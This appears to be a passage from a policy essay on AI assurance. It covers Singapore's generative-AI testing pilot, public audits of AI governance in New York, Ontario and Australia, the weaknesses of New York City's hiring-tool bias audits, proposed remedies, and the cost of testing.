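Singapore took a voluntary approach and tested whole applications. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which each application had to be live or being prepared for launch, and an outside organisation had to test it. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. They did not assess whether the organisation responsible for the application had followed its own procedures, so the pilot was narrower in scope than Kim and colleagues' method.

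The organisations cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and content safety. AI Verify Foundation reports that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety in public-facing applications. They usually used test data specific to the application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual situations. This makes sense because a general medical benchmark for language models wouldn't show whether an AI scribe can follow a consultation that switches between English and Malay.

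Testers relied mostly on human reviewers and other language models to mark the results. A model can mark thousands of answers quickly, but many participants warned that it needs controls. If the marking model confuses the same two drug names as the scribe, it will mark a dangerous note as correct. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

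The clearest change after the pilot was in guidance. IMDA drew on the pilot to develop a starter kit of voluntary guidelines, which initially covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has since used the kit in further testing, according to an AI Verify Foundation event notice from late 2025.

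The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test live applications in ten different industries, but weak evidence that testing improved those applications, because the organisers set out to develop norms and a market for testing and had no untested applications for comparison. Organisations that invite outside testers may also be more careful than most. The sandbox could produce better evidence at modest cost if its organisers chose at random which applicants to test first, measured every application's error rate six months later, and published the difference between the tested applications and those still waiting.

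### Do agencies follow their own rules?

Public audit offices sometimes check whether the faults they found have been fixed, which makes them a useful source of evidence. In 2023 New York's State Comptroller criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in city agencies, including the police and the education department. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes his office's follow-up, which found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April 2026. It had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But some of its risk assessments were voluntary, and it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools.

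Without an inventory, nobody can say how well the rules are working. Forty risk assessments would cover 80% of a city's AI tools if it had 50, but only 8% if it had 500. The city has this problem with both its own agencies and private employers, because it depends on them to report their use of AI.

State agencies had similar gaps. An audit released in April 2025 examined four of them, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* quotes the Comptroller as saying there was "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards". Such audits show whether assurance processes exist, but an agency without them may still happen to have tools that work well.

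The New York City follow-up also gives reason for caution about Ontario's response to its own auditor. Ontario's public bodies accepted nearly all of the recommendations, but accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, and readers should not count the faults as fixed until a follow-up audit confirms it.

When Australia's federal government piloted a draft of its AI impact assessment, agencies reported 43 uses of AI, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. They cleared 22 as low-risk after a short first assessment and took 14 on to the full assessment, while the type of assessment for the other seven is unknown. Agencies did not finish the full assessment for any of the 14 during the pilot, which may reflect the form's length or unfinished projects more than neglect. The government therefore gained much more experience with the short assessment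 than with the full one, which matters most for risky systems. Agencies have until April 2027 to assess their existing uses under the final rules, so it's too early to judge whether they comply.

### The argument that assurance gives false comfort

Critics of assurance can argue that it sometimes makes things worse:

1. The client controls what the reviewer examines.
2. Bad findings stay private.
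3. The public reads a pass as a guarantee.
4. So assurance can make an unsafe system look safe.

If the three premises are true of a particular system, so is the conclusion. That would not show that assurance does more harm than good overall, because a review that misleads the public might still lead the developer to fix something.

**Control of scope.** New York's law fits this premise well. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and they hire the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, who found that industry lobbying influenced the law's definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out disability, age and pregnancy.

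Public audit offices, not suppliers, decide what to examine, as the Comptroller did. But taking control away from the supplier isn't enough to make an assessment sound. For example, Ontario's criteria for AI scribes were badly weighted.

Auditors often have no duty to publish their findings, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. New York requires publication, but several audit firms told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

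An employer can have a financial reason not to publish an audit. *Null Compliance* puts the highest fine for a missing audit at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), while publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win much more in a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in that study were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry thought that many, if not most, tools on the market would score below that level.

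Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and half the tools fail the four-fifths rule because they have a ratio below 0.8. If every employer with a passing result publishes it, but only one in ten of the others does, readers will see 50 passing results and five failing ones. They will think that 91% of tools meet the rule.

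If readers knew which employers had a covered tool, they could treat silence as a bad sign. In New York, silence may also mean that the employer has no such tool, so letting employers decide whether their tools are covered protects those with something to hide.

But many bad results do become public. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a low ratio, the two auditors general published damning reports, and METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's safety case. The temptation described in the premise is strong, but some clients resist it and some laws overcome it.

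Some people treat a passed audit as a guarantee that a tool is unbiased. When the New York law took effect, one news outlet said it made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

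These examples show that journalists and sellers overstate what an audit means, but they don't show what job seekers believe. Most of the students in the 2024 study couldn't find an audit, and a passing result can't reassure applicants who never see it. Employers choosing software and politicians who think they have dealt with the problem may be most at risk of being misled. Nobody in these cases tested experimentally whether an audit changes how much people trust a tool, so this premise has the weakest support of the three.

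### Three remedies

New York could require every large employer to publish which hiring tools it uses, how much weight it gives them and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. This would help people interpret a missing audit. Some employers would misstate the weights, but a city can punish a false statement more easily than silence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register of audits that includes version numbers and keeps old audits. This would also let people see whether a tool had improved.

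Audit findings should be published, but employers who fear lawsuits may avoid testing altogether. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what a compulsory local audit reveals. A city can't waive federal law, and a broad safe harbour would be unfair to applicants whom a biased tool had already rejected. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's new law requires notices instead of bias audits from October 2027, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test, but not to disclose bad results.

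**Failure should have consequences.** A ratio below 0.8 should trigger a larger test by a set date, and the employer should suspend the tool if that test confirms the problem. An automatic ban would be too crude, because a fair tool can get a low ratio by chance. If such a tool advances 40% of each of two groups on average, and only 50 people from each group apply, the ratio will be below 0.8 about one time in three. With 1,000 from each group, this would almost never happen. The Gujarat trial supports real penalties, since the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those the regulator was most likely to punish.

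These remedies would make an audit harder to game, but they can't fix one that measures the wrong thing. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, a fully published audit of who scores above the median will still miss the women who never reach an interview.

### Cost and delay

Figures on cost are scattered and hard to compare. The Singapore pilot took "hundreds of hours", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. Even 900 hours would come to about 53 for each of the 17 applications, which is enough to find obvious faults but a small fraction of the 4,150 hours that the hypothetical benefits department needs for its manual checks. Small firms may struggle to pay for either the testing or the manual checks. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, a tester in the pilot, complained in AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* of "too much headache over the cost and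 complexity" of testing, particularly for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

The Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) budgets A$225.2 million over four years for AI in the federal public service. Of that, A$7.7 million, or about 3%, is for stronger AI governance and a committee to give non-binding advice on high-risk uses. The government is spending about 22 times as much on an AI platform and assistant for its staff, which gives a sense of its priorities. The A$7.7 million excludes the time agencies spend on their own assessments, so the full cost of assurance is higher.

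Weak rules also create more work for outsiders. Because New York City keeps no public register of bias audits, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding and processing 116 of them. A register would have saved most of the search, and applicants could have used it too.

Most recorded delays have been to the rules themselves. New York passed its law in late 2021 and postponed it twice before it took effect in July 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers about the use of AI in employment decisions, but by mid-June it had postponed the detailed rules on how to do so, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

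Whether the benefits department's manual checks are worth the money depends on what the team does with the results. The model wrongly flags about 7,500 correct claims a year. If the results led the team to cut that by a third, 2,500 fewer people would wait for their money each year. The checks take 4,150 hours, or about an hour and 40 minutes for each person spared in the first year. If the team launches the model unchanged, the department will have paid for those hours and about 7,500 people a year will still wait.
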